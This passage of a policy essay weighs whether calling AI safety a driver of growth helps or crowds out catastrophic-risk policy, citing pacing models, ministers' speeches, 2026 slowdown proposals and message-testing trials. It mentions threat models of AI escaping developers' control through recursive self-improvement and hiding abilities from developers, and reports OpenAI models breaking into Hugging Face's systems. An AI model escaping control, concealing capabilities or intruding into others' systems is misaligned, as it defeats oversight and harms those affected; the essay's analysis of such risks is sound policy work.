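| Risk over eight steps | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Time needed for eight steps | 4 years | 2 years |
| Risk over four years | 7.7% | 7.7% |

If the danger ends after eight steps, perhaps because AI has become good at controlling AI by then, the safety work has halved the total risk and the benefits arrive two years early. If developers keep going, people living through the next four years are no safer than before. Supporters and critics of the framing could both cite this table, and they would disagree about whether the dangerous period ends.

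The example favors speed in one respect, because it assumes that the risk per step stays at 0.5 percent however little time there is to study each model. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage, so a developer that hurries has less protection. But Gan also separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having one in use, which builds up month by month. If nobody learns anything useful during a delay, the extra months of exposure can raise the total risk.

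Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a similar conclusion about adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity wherever firms use it, but it may cause a disaster, and society learns over time how likely that is. If a disaster happens, some of the firms that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one. This favours adopting it slowly at first, then faster as years without a disaster make one seem less likely. Faster technical progress can even be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, if the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power.

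Wider use, which the trust argument treats as the benefit of safety, also increases what a disaster would destroy, according to Acemoglu and Lensman. Their argument is weaker where people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology, or where they can undo the harm. It applies more to a released pathogen, which nobody can recall, than to an AI system that reads X-rays poorly, which a hospital can switch off.

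### What talk of growth leaves out

The remaining argument is that if ministers keep saying that safety brings growth, people may stop discussing catastrophic risk and any policy that only such a risk could justify. Two speeches by politicians who made the growth argument give some idea of whether this happens.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, addressed the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she said almost at once that "some experts" worry about human extinction, and she warned against letting ambition make us "sleepwalk into our own undoing". She also said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." She linked safety to innovation only later, while defending the US AISI: "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads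 to more innovation."

Raimondo's speech refutes the strong form of the argument, since she talked about growth and extinction within minutes of each other. It lends some support to a weaker form, because the case for innovation seems to have limited what she was willing to do about extinction risk. Her rule would require someone with the power to block a release, but she stressed that the institute was not a regulator and praised its voluntary testing. She then recommended safety work as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation from government".

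Kyle was more optimistic in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said. He promised new jobs and a smaller state, and argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. He then renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Kyle kept the gravest dangers within the institute's work, although its new name looks like a retreat from safety. He said that it would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control, but would not decide what counts as bias. The subjects he ruled out were mostly lesser harms. Near the end he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", which is as blunt as anything the people he had just dismissed might say. Two paragraphs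 later he promised that the institute's testing was not a "blocker to innovation". He can't have meant both statements literally, because avoiding something at all costs must sometimes mean blocking a product.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, about the new name. He repeated his warning that risks might come from the models themselves, but this time left out "catastrophic" and "at all costs". One letter is weak evidence, though it shows how easily the stronger words can be dropped when the policy does not depend on them.

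A parliamentary debate in December 2025, *AI Safety* (Narayan, 2025), fits the critics' account better. Kanishka Narayan, replying for the government, began with growth zones and investment, then told MPs that Britain could not harness these opportunities unless AI was safe. He mentioned the UK AISI's work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not extinction or loss of human control, and he declined to predict when the government would legislate. He also argued that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. That is sensible for a tool that sorts job applications, but such regulation would come too late for a model that escapes from its developer's computers before release.

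The campaign group PauseAI objects instead that ministers misdescribe what a pause would involve. Liz Kendall attacked calls for a pause by warning that other countries would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. In *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, PauseAI replies that it wants an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, and that no serious advocate wants Britain to stop alone. Kendall had therefore rejected a proposal the group wasn't making. She could still have argued that such an agreement is unachievable, but that is a question about diplomacy, which arguments about growth don't settle.

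Even people who warn about catastrophe disagree about how much to say first about AI's benefits. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei criticised the exaggerated "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, but also complained that people now talked about opportunity and ignored real threats (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) has since made a similar complaint about Amodei. He finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and thinks Amodei asserts without argument that all will go well. Still, Amodei goes on to demand legal limits on speed in the essay Mowshowitz criticises. Hopeful language can therefore accompany strict proposals, though it may make readers take them less seriously.

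### Brakes for stopping

During 2026 some of the most prominent people in AI began to talk about brakes as a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car and told CNN that "all I have is a gas pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). He also wanted a "brake pedal" and, unlike Prabhakar, he wanted it in case the industry needed to stop.

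Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro had just explained why in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They thought that AI might soon be able to design and build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that small faults could then grow from one generation to the next until people lost control. They wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, though they did not call for an immediate halt. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

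Such a pause would be hard to arrange. Several rich laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Clark and Favaro point out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheats could take the lead. A single company could stop immediately, but they think this would mostly change who is in front. In Gan's model, too, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Sceptics noted that Anthropic had filed to go public only days earlier, and had recently dropped its own promise to hold back.

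The idea of a slowdown spread anyway. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government that month to help build the tools for a slowdown.

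On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They thus answered the argument about conflict directly, by ranking control above the product. But the proposal is weak on details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

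The same day, Amodei still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", but made the more specific suggestion of a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh, the law he wants would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The gap fits the externality argument well, since a company will accept some delay on its own and a longer one if its rivals must also wait.

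California's legislators took up the idea a week later. State senator Josh Becker and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, introduced a bill that would put what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits" on AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Developers could devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
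- They would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- They would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety and more capable models, and independent evaluators would verify them.
- The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

Senator Becker said that his AI pacing bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest. In Washington, Representative Ro Khanna has planned a national ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and the headline of Stan (2026) gives the reason as *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Becker's own announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is milder. It describes the aim as making sure that safety "keeps pace with innovation", although the bill would do so partly by holding innovation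 back.

The cap on computing power resembles the common rule in Gan's model more closely than the White House accord does, because it limits speed directly. But Gan's rule binds every competitor, and a Californian law would probably not apply to developers in China. Clark and Favaro had warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up.

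## What different messages do to lawmakers and the public

Supporters of the framing often accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. But they argue that warnings do not persuade people, and that promising growth can win money for safety testing from ministers who would be embarrassed by talk of extinction. Several recent experiments bear on parts of this argument.

### Warnings and the public

The result that most favours them comes from a randomised trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, describes the trial. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, compared with 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses and 38 for harm to relationships.

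A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled its index to the highest-scoring message. If so, the score of 14 for extinction means that it came far behind the environment, not that it moved 14 percent of readers. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions. But it compared harms only with one another, so it does not show whether a promise of innovation would have done better than any of them. It also measured the public, while ministers and officials make most decisions about testing budgets.

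Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is awkward for the framing because a promise of growth is unlikely to make anyone angry. Supporters could answer that they want a minister's quiet consent and don't need to mobilize the public.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and got a similar ranking, with jobs and children at the top and existential risk at the bottom. They suggest that existential risk ranks low because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential change and don't connect extinction to their own lives. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises advocates to describe harm to particular communities, with real-life examples.

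People may still worry about a danger that does not move them to act. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) asked 2,004 British adults to pick AI's most important drawback. The most common choice, at 24 percent, was that AI is outrunning regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm, while only 15 percent chose the loss of middle-income jobs. The top answer may have done well partly because its wording is milder than "extinction".

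No known trial directly tests the message "safety enables innovation". The closest is another part of the same study by Teneo, a consultancy that sells advice on persuasion. Teneo randomly assigned people to read one of five short arguments for AI, or none, and then asked whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain.

| Message | Support for more use of AI |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
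| Rules and safeguards can manage the risks and build confidence | 45% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |

Only the public services message made a statistically significant difference to support for AI. The safeguards message had no measurable effect even though 63 percent of its readers found it believable, which is a bad result for the trust argument. The two economic messages did little better, so neither half of the framing worked by itself. However, each group had only about 330 people, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of a few points. Teneo also didn't ask about support for safety rules, which the safeguards message might have raised.

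### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some people who work on AI's present harms want less talk of extinction for a different reason. They think it uses up attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts, and then answers, a 2023 call by the editors of *Nature* to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

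*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. So even a headline can change what people fear, though Social Change Lab's result suggests that the fear seldom leads them to act.

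The public can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a regulator's staff have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If an institute's staff spend a month testing whether a model will evade its developers, they cannot spend that month on biased hiring software. Talk of growth also takes up officials' time, which critics of extinction talk seldom take into account.

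### Warnings and lawmakers

The best controlled evidence on lawmakers predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators about AI and invited them to a webinar, an experiment they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Some emails stressed economic and technological competition, and others stressed ethical problems such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, their paper on the experiment, reports that legislators responded equally to the two, so appealing to the economy had no advantage, even with politicians. But the researchers measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, not votes, and neither kind of email was about extinction.

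Teneo also asked 102 British MPs which arguments would most persuade MPs. Among arguments against AI, 29 percent chose large-scale or irreversible harm, close behind fraud and abuse at 31 percent. Among reassurances, only 10 percent chose the government's testing of advanced models, while 33 percent chose the claim that AI will augment more jobs than it replaces. These MPs evidently thought grave warnings could persuade their colleagues, though MPs can misjudge each other.

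ControlAI has tried such warnings on a large scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its adviser Leticia García Martínez describes meetings between late 2024 and May 2025 with members of both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures. One in three of the lawmakers signed a statement that mentioned extinction and called for regulation of the most powerful systems, although people had told the group that no lawmaker would sign if it mentioned extinction.

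García Martínez first showed listeners the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the names. If she had opened by claiming without support that AI might kill everyone, they would have asked how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to answer. She also quoted Peter Kyle's warning in Munich about loss of control. His speech was full of promises about growth, but it still gave campaigners something to show his colleagues.

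This is a campaign's report of its own meetings, and it has no comparison group. The lawmakers had agreed to a briefing on AI risk, so they were probably more open to the subject than other lawmakers, and nobody knows how many would have signed after a talk about trust and growth. The result does refute the prediction that none would sign. Andrea Miotti writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group had more than 110 supporters among British lawmakers by the end of 2025.

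Blunt warnings have won allies in Parliament but have not yet led to any rules, which are harder to get from politicians than a signature on a statement. Eleven MPs from three parties have sponsored an amendment to create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

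### The case for bluntness

Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that more people should do as ControlAI does. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound ashamed of their fears teach others to dismiss those fears. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest concern other guests would voice was that AI might help Iran build a nuclear weapon. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and this could start within three years.

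Soares also argues that modest requests make grave warnings hard to believe. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He describes it as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports, and he had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors, and that anyone who expected everybody to die would ask for more than a report. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

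Soares offers new evidence from the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is a surprisingly good response, but from very few people, and praising a book is easier than voting for a law. Soares admits that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public. A commenter also objected that treating a disputed claim as obvious can make listeners feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should take their listeners' beliefs into account. He accepts politeness but objects to leaving out the main point.

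### The case for starting elsewhere

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes catastrophic risk seriously and praises ControlAI's work in Parliament, but argues that campaigners should approach the public through harms closer to home. It reasons that companies can lobby to delay a safety law, dilute it and later repeal it, and that they usually win while the subject is technical and few people are watching, but find this harder once voters care. In February 2026 PauseAI's biggest protest drew about 300 people in London, whereas a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the petition did stop the data centre.

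The hope is that rules adopted to address a narrow harm will later expand to cover others. A coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, and the campaign that followed her death helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. Similarly, a law on children's chatbots might require independent testing and incident reports, which regulators could later extend to frontier models. The author calls this the least proven part of the argument. The plan could also fail here, because a test of whether a chatbot flirts with children will not detect a model that is hiding its abilities from its developers.

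The post is poor support for the claim that safety enables innovation. Both avoid opening with extinction, but the post recommends starting with a harm that people can see and resent, which is nearly the opposite of telling them that safety will help the industry grow.

### Honesty

Soares says people sometimes accuse him of trying to avoid a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. Even if bluntness lost votes, it might still be wrong for a speaker to hide what she thinks. She can honestly choose which true reason to give first, but leaving out her main reason is more doubtful, and denying it is a lie.

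Suppose an adviser fears that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and also believes that tested models will sell better. She is briefing a minister for growth on a law that would give the UK AISI twelve weeks to test each frontier model before release, and the power to block the release. Four weeks would be enough to check for faults that customers care about, such as leaks of private data. Testers would spend the other eight looking for signs that the model might escape human control.

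She could start by saying that banks will buy tested models more readily, then explain that she mostly wants the law because a future model could kill people on an enormous scale. The sales argument is honest only if she believes it, and because the evidence on trust and adoption is mixed, she should say "may" more often than "will". The minister might decide that she is a doomer and stop listening. If he keeps listening, she can win all twelve weeks and the power to block, because he knows what they are for. If he asks her to cut the timetable to four weeks so that British firms get new models sooner, she can reply that this would satisfy customers but leave the worst danger untested. He may still insist on the cut, but he will understand the risk.

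Alternatively, she could talk only about sales. Everything she said would be true, and she might win a testing law from a minister who would have ended the meeting if she had mentioned extinction. A later government could strengthen that law, so this is a real gain. But when he asks for a four-week test, he is right, given the only reasons she has offered. She must then accept a test that misses what she most fears, or mention extinction for the first time, when it will sound like an excuse. Whether her silence was dishonest depends on what he was relying on her for. She has misled nobody if he asked only about sales and another official was covering security, but if he expected her full assessment, she has knowingly left him with a false idea of why the law matters. She would also fail Soares's test, which is whether a speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue".

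The minister might ask the adviser whether the law is really about extinction. If she says no, she can get the same law she would have got by not raising the subject, perhaps with a more relaxed minister. But when he then asks for four weeks of testing instead of twelve, she cannot defend the longer period without admitting that she lied. By then he may have repeated her assurance to Parliament, and opponents of testing who find out will have a good reason to distrust the next adviser who says that a safety law is only about growth.
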